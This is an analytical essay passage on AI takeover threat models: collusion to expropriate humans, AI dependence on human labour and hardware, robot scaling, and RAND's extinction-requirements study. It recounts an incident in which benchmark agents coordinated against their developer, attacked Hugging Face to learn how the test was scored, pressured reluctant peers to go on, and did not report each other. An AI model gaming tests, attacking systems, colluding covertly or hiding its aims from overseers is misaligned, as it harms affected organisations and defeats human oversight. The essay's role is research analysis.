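Even if AIs need contracts and property among themselves, they may not need to include people. Byrnes argued that AIs that don't care about humans would all gain by agreeing to kill humans and divide their property. Under bargaining theory, a deal that avoids a war could still be extortion. As AIs grew stronger, they would lose less in a war and humans would have less to offer, until the best deal available to humans might be a painless death. AIs could do this without perfect unity if they agreed enough to leave human property unprotected by their rules.

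The usual reply is that robbing humans would be dangerous for the AIs too, since newer models could later rob them in the same way. The line between human and AI property might also be hard to draw if AIs had lent money to people or owned shares in the same companies. Barnett adds that humans, unlike wild animals, can negotiate, keep agreements and perhaps enhance their own abilities. He also argues that as humans became easier to harm, they would become less of an obstacle, so AIs would have less reason to harm them. He expects the economy to grow so much that humans could retire comfortably even if AIs extorted something from them.

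Suppose humans own a fraction *h* of all wealth, and the AIs can take it without a fight and share it in proportion to what each already has. Each AI's wealth is then multiplied by 1/(1 − *h*). If the precedent creates a probability *r* that the AI later loses everything in the same way, its expected wealth is multiplied by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *h*), so the theft raises its expected wealth whenever *r* is less than *h*. A 6 percent risk is therefore enough to deter the theft if humans own 5 percent of wealth, but the risk would have to be above 90 percent if they own 90 percent.

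Humans own almost everything now, so AIs' fear of setting a bad precedent would protect humans least at the start. Barnett expects humans to have enough control over the physical world then to defend themselves. His reply works if AIs become rich through trade before they can take human property by force.

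## The view that dependence on hardware and human labour holds AI back

Barnett's reply depends on people's control of the physical world. So does a separate argument, which applies whatever AIs want and whoever they side with. An AI runs on chips, which need power, cooling and eventually repair and replacement. People do much of this work, so an AI that killed everyone today would soon stop running.

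Even if the argument is right, an AI could still take over, but it would first need a way to maintain and expand its infrastructure without human labour, such as a large population of robots, unless it could take control of people and keep them working. Building the robots would take time, and people might notice or limit how many were built. The argument also depends on the AI wanting to keep running. An AI that only wanted people to stop emitting carbon could achieve its goal by killing everyone, even if it shut down as a result. But most of the goals in takeover stories, including making paperclips, need an AI that goes on working.

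### How long the power would last

Estimates of how long the AI would keep running if everyone died range from days to months. The shortest are based on the electricity grid, where operators have to match supply to demand from second to second. Demand would change suddenly, some power stations would disconnect automatically to prevent damage, and nobody would restart them or deliver their fuel. The longer estimates allow for the possibility that some hydroelectric and nuclear plants might run for weeks or months without staff. An AI that had taken over the grid's computers could also shut down the parts it didn't need in an orderly way and keep the rest running.

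Data centres have backup power, but it lasts only a short time. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, plans for one of Anthropic's sites include 238 diesel emergency generators. These would stop when the diesel ran out.

An AI could avoid the grid by using solar panels, which can work for about 30 years. Epoch AI reports that a standard rack of 72 Nvidia chips draws over 100 kilowatts. A 400-watt panel that averages a fifth of its rated output supplies 80 watts, so the rack would need a modest solar farm of at least 1,250 panels, plus batteries for the night and extra power for cooling. At the efficiency that Forkast reported for Nvidia's GB300 system, 100 kilowatts would run about 9,000 coding agents.

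A small population of AIs could therefore outlive the grid if it had a site ready and robots to maintain the site. Some people think one AI could be enough to start with, if it were as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and had a single solar-powered chip to run on and two robots to control. The robots would take chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, repair each other, and build more robots from spare parts. Each chip they connected would run another copy of the AI. Even someone who expects the grid to fail within two weeks can accept that such an AI might rebuild industry, though slowly and with difficulty.

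Estimates of how slowly an AI would rebuild industry are guesses. A pessimistic one is that an AI which wrecked industry before automating it could not produce robots in quantity for at least 300 years, because it would have few chips to run on and the easily reached raw materials would be gone. Those more optimistic about the AI's prospects answer that it would inherit everything people had made, including hundreds of millions of chips, and would be in no hurry.

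It is also unclear how long those chips would last. Some people expect them to last decades if the AI kept them cool and clean, but most chips in today's AI data centres are only a few years old. If a fraction *f* of the chips failed each year, (1 − *f*)ᵗ of them would remain after *t* years. At 5 percent a year, half would be gone after about 13 years, and at 20 percent after about three. Better software could make up for the losses for a while. If each year 20 percent of the chips failed but the AIs halved the computing power each copy needed, the number of copies could still grow by 60 percent a year.

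### From quartz to a running AI

Software improvements would eventually run out, and the AIs would then need new chips. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, used the ability to meet this need without humans as the test of whether AIs still need people. In early 2026 she defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and supporting chips, factories, power plants and robots that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

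Intelligence alone would not meet this definition. AIs might know how to build and repair a power plant while people still did the work, and if those people died, the AIs might not be able to deploy robots in time. Cotra expects any gap between knowing how to do the work and being able to do it to be short, because she thinks AI companies and their suppliers would race to automate their own work. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

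People currently work at every stage of the hardware supply chain. First, miners dig up quartz, a mineral made of silicon and oxygen, and refiners extract nearly pure silicon from it. Other companies melt the silicon in crucibles, grow it into large crystals and slice these into wafers, the thin discs on which manufacturers build chips. The crucibles are made of exceptionally pure quartz, much of which comes from mines around Spruce Pine in North Carolina. When Hurricane Helene stopped those mines in September 2024, people had to repair roads and restore power before normal shipments could resume.

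Lithography machines then use light to print circuit patterns on the wafers. A single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and its engineers install and service them in customers' factories. An AI starting from scratch might do without these machines. Electron beams can draw finer patterns with much simpler equipment, but they work too slowly for any company to make ordinary chips this way at a profit. An AI with no competitors could make up for the slowness by filling enormous warehouses with electron-beam machines. The present supply chain is complicated partly because companies designed it to keep costs down, so an AI could manage with a simpler one.

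Fabs, the factories that turn wafers into chips, already use machines for most of the handling. They still need people because equipment breaks or drifts out of adjustment, and someone has to know how to fix it.

Data centres need the most workers during construction. Epoch AI reports that about 3,000 workers were on site at OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025, and that the site takes around two years to build. xAI reportedly built its Colossus 1 cluster in 122 days. Once a data centre is built, technicians have to replace failed parts and maintain the cooling system, because the chips have to shut down if its pumps stop. The chips sit too close together for air to cool them, so a liquid carries the heat away through metal plates, and pumps and chillers move it outdoors.

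Many of the new American data centres rely on natural gas, either through the grid or from on-site turbines. People maintain the wells, pipelines and turbines, and repair power lines after storms. A solar farm needs much less maintenance, but its panels and batteries come from factories with long supply chains.

It is hard to say where the supply chain ends. A chip factory needs pumps and ultrapure water, pumps need bearings, and bearings need steel. The AIs would need a good part of today's heavy industry, though not the parts of the economy that feed and house eight billion people.

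### The debate between Cotra and Lee

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. She defended this forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee put the chance of such a population within 20 years at under 10 percent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

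Cotra expects AI research to speed up first. On her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she predicted that within a couple of years AIs would be able to continue AI research without people, however badly. A couple of years after that, removing the AIs from research would slow it more than removing the people. Within another year, people would only get in the way. The resulting AIs could probably learn new skills, including mining, electrical engineering and robot control, from far less data than today's systems need. She thinks producing AI without people would then mainly require putting AIs in enough places and building enough machines for them to operate.

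Lee bases his forecast largely on seeing robots take longer to spread than expected. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from Starship delivered lunch. They seemed to work well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are not everywhere. Lee suspects that reliability, maintenance and thin profits held them back. He also pointed to Waymo, whose self-driving cars work, though it will be years before most taxis are driverless. Even after someone builds a robot with all the relevant human abilities, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

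These examples don't fit the AI industry perfectly. Waymo's long delay was largely due to software, the area where AI has improved fastest. Starship sells a cheap service at a low margin, whereas AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make. Lee's worry about repair seems harder to answer.

**Hands and bodies.** Cotra leans towards thinking that robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks current bodies are not good enough either. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, which human hands judge with the help of many touch sensors. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels. Others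 reply that robots could make do with different sensors, as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes.

A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals. Lee contrasted this with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repair after a few days. How long robots last greatly affects how many can work at once. If factories made 10 million robots a year and each failed beyond repair after a week, only about 190,000 would be working at any time. If each lasted ten years, the same factories could eventually keep 100 million at work.

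Lee also doubts that companies will want humanoid robots for most jobs. A machine bolted to the floor may do 95 to 99 percent of a task more cheaply, with a person bringing the parts and fixing the machine. Even extensive automation of this kind could still require people. If people do only 1 percent of the work they did before, a hundredfold increase in output would require as many workers as before. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining tasks, much as general language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time.

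Lee imagined that everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of specialists know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra replied that companies will have trained AIs on this work because automating it is profitable. She added that future AIs may be good enough at learning to work it out by reading and experimenting, though they would do it badly at first.

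Lee questioned how profitable it would be to automate chip fabs. Replacing the workers would save their salaries, but a fab might not run much faster without them. Cotra replied that the larger gain would come from building more fabs, which is slow partly because trained people are scarce. Lee granted that people would push for such automation, but the incentive is weaker further up the supply chain, where a small valve supplier may have no reason to record what its mechanics know.

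**How many people AI needs.** Cotra guessed that today's AI population could not survive without tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. Cotra thinks this number is important to track and wants someone to map what people and machines do at each stage of the whole chain. Without such a map, both forecasts rely heavily on intuition.

Cotra and Lee disagreed about how few human workers would be enough before robots could replace them all. Cotra suggested that millions of robots might need only thousands of people for the odd jobs around them. Lee thought this was far too few, because these jobs are scattered around the world. A mine in Chile needs someone on site, and other people have to climb telephone poles or pull cables through crawl spaces. He agreed, however, that AIs directing willing workers through cameras and earpieces could run a society a decade or more before robots could replace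 those workers.

Cotra and Lee both said what would change their minds. Cotra would expect self-sufficiency to take longer if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next two or three years, or if machines did not take over more of the chain. She also wants to see whether robot hands are improving and whether the obstacle is knowledge or money. Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner if humanoid robots rapidly became cheaper, more numerous and easier to repair, even if their hands stayed crude, since people could redesign equipment with bigger knobs. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people were still essential.

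Earlier forecasts are not much help. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) listed 21 technologies that AI would need, from self-repair to finding raw materials, and used several language models to rate each one's difficulty. The results suggested that complete independence could take more than a century. But ratings by language models from 2024 mostly reflect what people had already written about these problems, so they hardly count as separate evidence.

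### Robot numbers

Humanoid robot production has risen sharply, which is one of the signs Lee said he would watch for. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimated that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Counts for the first half of 2026 vary by a factor of two. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives three counts, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives a fourth, and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) gives the highest.

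| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 worldwide |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 worldwide |
| China's Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000 from China alone |
| China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 | over 40,000 from China alone |

These robots do not yet replace many workers. Denain and Rivière found that most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing, and warned that such fast growth from a tiny base may not last. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) does describe growing use in industry, but robots bought for marketing should count for very little in Lee's test.

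Liao (2026), in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, reports that the bank Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of China's shipments for the whole year from 28,000 to 50,000. Since nearly all humanoids come from China, 50,000 is a reasonable starting point for a calculation. If output doubles every year, the time until factories make 10 million a year is

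*t* = log₂(10,000,000 ÷ 50,000) = log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 years,

which means around 2034. The total number ever made would pass 10 million about a year earlier. Disagreement over the current count hardly affects this, because starting with twice as many robots saves only one year. The doubling time matters far more. The next table uses the same starting point with the recent doubling times that Denain and Rivière estimated for various kinds of robot.

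| Growth rate | Doubling time | Years until output reaches 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 6 months | 3.8 |
| Four-legged robots | 10 months | 6.4 |
| The example above | 12 months | 7.6 |
| Drones | 33 months | 21 |
| Factory robot arms | 98 months | 62 |

With yearly doubling, factories would have made about 51 million humanoids by the end of 2035. That is close to Cotra's guess for the number of people AI needs today, and the date is just within her ten years. AI might need fewer robots than people, since a robot could work more hours. The number of robots needed therefore doesn't make her forecast unreasonable. Whether the robots could do the work and how long they would last are harder questions, and Lee currently has the stronger case on both.

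The need for factories and parts could slow the growth in humanoid robots. Denain and Rivière calculated that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with around 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Such a factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if funding is unlimited, and usually two years or more elsewhere. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Manufacturers worldwide make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so current supply would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year even if the reducers were used for nothing else. More dexterous hands could triple the number each robot needs.

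None of these limits looks permanent. Reducers do not need the extreme precision or clean rooms of chip-making, and Chinese companies are expanding production. Industry can also respond quickly to sudden demand. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the mobilisation for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Denain and Rivière considered a case in which robots suddenly become much more useful at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. So yearly doubling could be too slow an assumption if robots become good enough for ordinary manual work.

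Their estimates leave out robots that build other robots, and assume that human managers and workers run the expansion. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government tables of what every industry buys from every other to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. It finds that physical output would double about once a year, compared with once every few decades now. Each year, machinery would replace what wore out and also produce as much new machinery as already existed. But this estimate describes growth after full automation, and people like Lee mainly doubt how soon that will come.

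A misaligned AI might not have to build any of these robots itself, because companies will make and buy them for their own reasons. RAND, an American research organisation, has warned that a software update might one day be enough to make millions of robots serve hostile AIs. If that happened, robots sold as tools would weaken the protection that comes from AI's need for human labour.

### What an AI would need to cause extinction

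In 2025, RAND published a separate study of whether AI could kill every human. Michael Vermeer, who led it, described the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and the deliberate heating of the planet, but not whether an AI would want to kill everyone.

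They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Diseases were more worrying. A germ that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. A combination of germs could come close to killing everyone, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Heating the planet could cause extinction if someone secretly made a few hundred million tonnes of certain very powerful greenhouse gases.

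The study concluded that an AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without people to maintain it. The last requirement restates the dependence argument, and the study shows that it would matter well before the last person died. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's judgement that once a plague had killed enough people, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The AI would then have to find the survivors without power or working data centres.

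A plague could deprive AI of essential workers even if it left more people alive than AI needs. If AI depends on 40 million people, about half a percent of humanity, a plague that killed 99 percent of people would leave about twice that number. But it would also kill 99 percent of chip fab engineers and grid operators. If a thousand people knew how to do an essential job, about ten would survive, probably in different places and with more urgent things to do. To prevent this, an AI would have to protect people with essential skills in advance, which would be hard to do secretly.

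The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, criticised the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that a superintelligence need not limit itself to three methods people had thought of. It also said that taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction, and that an AI already in control could kill the survivors at any time. The second objection matters more here because the AI could build robots before then, so its initial need for people would delay an extinction without preventing it.

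### Microscopic machines

An AI might also become self-sufficient without millions of large robots. Bacteria copy themselves within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen, and Cotra suggests that AIs might eventually run on microscopic machines that copy themselves in a similar way. In the debate, she imagined superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in the laboratory research needed to make the first of these machines.

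This would shorten the timetable. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, and growing from that to a tonne takes about 60 doublings. Machines that doubled once a day could do it in two months, given enough energy and raw material. Humanoid robots that doubled once a year would complete only a sixth of a doubling in that time.

But bacteria prove only that tiny machines can copy themselves. They do not make chips or repair power lines, and an AI would need machines that could also build something to run it. Brains show that biological material can compute, so in principle an AI might grow its own hardware in tanks, but nobody knows how to do this. Lee similarly pointed out that aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways, but no engineer can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch.

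The disagreement is mostly about how much a superintelligence could work out by thinking. Cotra and Lee differ on how quickly such an AI could invent radically new technology. Cotra finds it hard to give rapid invention a very low probability. Lee accepts that enough clever AIs would probably find something, but thinks it might take decades. Other sceptics expect the experiments to take only a year or so, which would still rule out a sudden takeover by an AI with nothing but a design. Calculation can reduce the number of experiments, but cells and new materials often behave in ways that nobody predicted, and growing and testing them takes time. Until the new technology worked, the AI would depend on laboratories, suppliers and power that people control, and one odd order or failed experiment might make someone look more closely.

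## What AI agents have done when they could cooperate

The arguments for a unified bloc and for rivalry are mostly about future AIs. But in July 2026, more than a thousand AI agents that their developer meant to keep apart found one another and worked together for days. This is the best evidence so far of what copies of a model do when they can cooperate against their developer's wishes, though several circumstances made cooperation unusually easy.

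### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. Each task asks an agent to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of hidden data, called a flag, as proof. In an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs, the specified flaw does not let anyone reach the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant each to work alone. Some had enough budget to run for days, and as a result many agents spent a long time on impossible tasks.

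Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next for METR and Redwood Research. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could see it. More than 50 agents were posting there within hours. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to send over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved were instances of an internal OpenAI research model, and about 5 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

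Most of the attackers hoped to learn how OpenAI marked the test. The agents had already found a way to produce the correct flag for any task, but they thought the scoring software would check their records and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. In fact, the software made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been in contact through the board since at least four hours before the attack began and were active there at its height. Over 90 percent of them took part, though some only briefly.

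This does not mean that 90 percent of all the copies would have joined. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6 percent of them, and most of the others may never have found it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI also found that the longer it let an agent work, the more likely the agent was to use the board. So most of the 533 were stuck agents that had kept trying for a long time.

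### Handing over work and giving orders

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived that had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the new agent, which called the founder its predecessor, continued from there. Hanson and Patel disagreed about whether copies could pass on what they had learned. These two agents did so through written notes, which the second agent seems to have trusted without much checking.

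The newcomer became the board's main organiser for a time. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active, and many recipients gave parts of their work to others. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to it.

The agents also developed rules. An agent could own a shared job, tell others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a spare copy but did not replace the file right away, because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. It checked how another agent had handled a similar situation, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked the teammate.

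The agents' similarity probably made cooperation easier. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense on their own, perhaps because the sender and reader were instances of the same model working on similar tasks. Two agents also appear to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. This somewhat supports the idea that copies' choices are linked. But thinking alike also wasted effort, and the organiser complained that too many agents were doing the same work.

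### Agents that risked their own task

Many agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own task. Agents rarely made explicit trades, in which one offered help in return for the same favour. Wijk and colleagues saw no agents trying to free-ride, although an agent could have concentrated on its own task and encouraged others to do the work that benefited everyone.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that might end their own run. The organiser appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take part. One agent agreed and then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another told it that its score was already lost and that the result would save hundreds of others. In its written reasoning, the reluctant agent mentioned a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, but also fairness. It apparently went ahead. Several volunteers'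 runs ended early.

Expecting help in return does not explain this well. Selfish players may cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they expect to meet again. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *δ* of another, and that each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. With the payoffs used earlier, lasting cooperation yields an average total of 3/(1 − *δ*). Defecting yields 5 at once and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation is better if *δ* is above one half. An agent about to finish has a *δ* near zero, so a selfish one should stop helping, yet many of the volunteers that recruiters found were about to finish.

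The volunteers may still have cared very little about the others, because many of them had almost nothing to lose. Let *p* be a volunteer's chance of passing its own task, which the experiment would reduce to zero, and let *G* be the number of extra passes that the experiment would give other agents on average. If the volunteer values another agent's pass at a fraction *a* of its own, it should volunteer when

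*aG > p*.

Suppose the experiment would raise 300 other agents' chances by one percentage point each, so that *G* is 3. An agent with a 1 percent chance of passing should volunteer if *a* is above 1/300, and an agent with a 50 percent chance should volunteer if *a* is above 1/6.

The cases the investigators describe fit this calculation fairly well. One agent volunteered with a very large budget left, but only after reasoning that its own prospects might already be close to zero. Another had proposed a kind of experiment that could show the group how the scorer worked, and prepared to run one itself. It was more than 90 percent confident in the flag it already had. It estimated that the experiment had less than a 5 percent chance of helping and put the risk to its own task at over 10 percent, perhaps over 20 percent. It cancelled the experiment minutes before submitting.

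This looks like a mostly selfish goal combined with a small concern for others or a trained habit of helping. It is far from Shulman's superorganism, whose members accept deletion as routine. The reasons agents gave for joining the attack support this interpretation. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier found that 97 wanted information about the scorer and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. An agent could have more than one reason, and the investigators did not check the classifier's labels carefully.

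### Broken holds, false names and refusals

Agents clashed mainly over shared resources. One found that someone had changed its files despite its request to hold off, and suspected that whoever did it was reckless or malicious. Another complained that a group was blocking a shared queue with constant updates and had ignored requests to pause. One agent reduced the veto system to a formality by announcing a risky plan, allowing about 40 seconds for objections, and going ahead when none arrived.

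The agents also had trouble knowing who was speaking. On July 13, one admitted it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. Within about an hour, agents began signing important messages cryptographically, so that readers could check that a message came from the agent that had claimed the name. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys for checking their signatures and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

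This shows how quickly AIs may be able to build tools for trusting one another. But a signature proves only who sent a message, not whether the sender will keep its word. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligences to inspect one another's goals, and these agents did nothing comparable.

A few agents refused to take part. One read about the attack, called it malicious, and stayed out. OpenAI reports that others also withdrew, and that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Other agents objected to particular tactics. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it.

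These scruples rarely changed what agents did, and pressure could overcome them. One agent stopped because it thought it should not harm real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and carried on.

No agent reported the others to people. A search of the records found three to six agents that considered it, but none tried. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had even a 0.25 percent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would have been about 95 percent. This weakens the hope that a plot among many AIs will leak because so many are involved, at least when nearly all of them are copies of one model.

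The incident is not a fair test of using AIs as informers, because OpenAI had offered no reward for reporting and the agents saw no easy way to do it. Some decided that reporting was not their job. Drexler's argument about collusion also relies on diverse AIs, and these agents were very similar. Still, the incident suggests that developers cannot expect copies to report each other without training them to do so and giving them somewhere to report to.

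### What the agents stood to gain

Each agent had a self-regarding goal, which was to get its own task marked as passed. Goals of this kind made the copies rivals in the earlier example of two copies and one chip. But in ExploitGym, one agent could pass without making it harder for any other agent to pass. They all faced the same obstacle, and any agent that found a way around it could share the method while giving up almost nothing.

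Suppose 200 agents are stuck and each has a 1 percent chance of finding a method that works for everyone. If they all share what they find, each agent's chance of passing rises from 1 percent to 87 percent, so even completely selfish agents should agree to share.

Suppose only 10 of the 200 agents are allowed to pass. Sharing gives each agent a chance of about 4 percent, which is still better than 1 percent without sharing, but an agent that finds the method first would do best to keep it secret. The same agents with the same goal would then have a commitment problem. We don't know from the incident what they would have done. Their quarrels over queues and files, which one agent could spoil for another, may be a sign that rivalry would have been much more common under such a limit.

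Training also helps explain the cooperation. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool, and it thinks they first sent unofficial messages because they generalised from this training. During one of the research model's training runs, serious forms of unofficial communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. The agents may therefore have cooperated more because of what they learned in training than because they shared weights.

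That is worrying because companies have strong commercial reasons to train agents that work well together, but it also means that developers can influence the result. OpenAI says it is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure on this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. If the behaviour came from a fixed hostile goal in the weights, it should not depend so heavily on the setting, unless the model was hiding that goal.

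The agents were only trying to score well on a test. They did not seek lasting control over anything, and the investigators found very little reasoning about how to deceive people. The incident is therefore strong evidence that copies can organise themselves quickly and on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that they would unite in a struggle for power. It is even weaker evidence that AIs with different goals would cooperate, because although instances of GPT-5.6 Sol joined those of another model, both models came from one company and were taking the same test.

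### Limits of the investigation

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from June 26 to July 13. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. They did not cover a later break-in at OpenAI itself. They spent six days on the company's premises and could not run the research model responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

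The investigators had records of a little over 90 percent of what agents did on the board. But there were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. For this they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. The investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

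This casts more doubt on the accounts of loyalty and sacrifice than on the number of messages. Those accounts depend more on which stories the AI selected and how it summarised them. The number of messages comes from a direct copy of the board, and the investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in their records. An agent's written reasoning may also be a poor guide to why it acted.

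Early on July 12, many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, suddenly stopped, probably because something outside the test shut them down. So nobody knows how they would have used what they had learned together when submitting their own answers.

### Repeating the incident with other models

Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, tried to reproduce parts of the incident under controlled conditions. They divided it into four steps and ran publicly available models through an imitation of each one, 64 times per model. A program simulated the other agents by leaving messages for the model to find.

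Agents rarely asked other agents for help, but they did so much more often when Slocum and colleagues added one sentence telling the model that it had been trained to collaborate. Models also differed greatly in how much they considered other agents. When the Chinese model GLM 5.2 found notes from agents seeking help, it reasoned about those agents 2 percent of the time. Its successor, GLM 5.3, did so 92 percent of the time and often shared what it had found.

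These tests have their own problems. Some models worked out that a request for help would raise their score, and Slocum and colleagues had to exclude runs in which a model had read the scoring code. Still, the difference between GLM 5.2 and GLM 5.3 is hard to reconcile with the idea that AIs cooperate simply because they are AIs, and it suggests that newer models may be more inclined to cooperate.

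*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) traced agents' coordination to one line of their configuration. Agents began coordinating on a message board when that line listed the board and no rule forbade messages. When the line listed a read-only source of files instead, none of 70 agents posted anything, although the board was still running.

The replication also included 233 agents that held keys. Agents that could not finish their task asked for help on the board, but none of the key holders opened it, so they never saw the requests and shared no keys. This result favours neither the view that copies would act as a bloc nor the view that they would be rivals. It suggests that copies may fail to cooperate merely because they do not look for each other, and that safeguard is fragile if a single line of text can remove it.

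### Playing games with copies

Economists often study cooperation with public goods games, in which each player decides how much to pay into a pot that benefits everyone. In the version used by Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, two AI models each receive 10 points in every round. The experimenters multiply whatever the models contribute by 1.6 and divide it equally. If a model contributes *C* points and the total contribution is *T*, the model ends the round with

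(10 − *C*) + 1.6*T*/2 points.

A model therefore loses 0.2 points for each point it contributes, while the other model gains 0.8. Both models get 16 points if they contribute everything and 10 if they contribute nothing. If one keeps everything while the other contributes everything, the first gets 18 and the second gets 8. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which models can also contribute only some of their points.

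Long and Teplica told some models that they were playing another AI agent and told others that they were playing themselves. They also instructed some models to favour the common good and some to favour their own score, and gave the rest neither instruction. Each pair of models played 100 games of 20 rounds for each combination of instructions. In a second experiment, they reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the rules each round, and stopped asking the models to explain their choices. The table shows how many more points a model contributed per round, on average, when told it was playing itself.

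| Model | Both favour the common good: first experiment | Second experiment | Both favour their own score: first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

In the first experiment, models with selfish instructions contributed 2 to 3 points more when told they were playing a copy. The twin argument predicts this, since a player that expects its opponent to make the same choice does better by contributing. According to one sentence in the paper, selfish pairs contributed less, but the paper's table shows that they contributed more. Models instructed to favour the common good contributed less when told they were playing a copy, which the argument does not predict. In the second experiment, most of the effects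 were smaller, and some changed direction.

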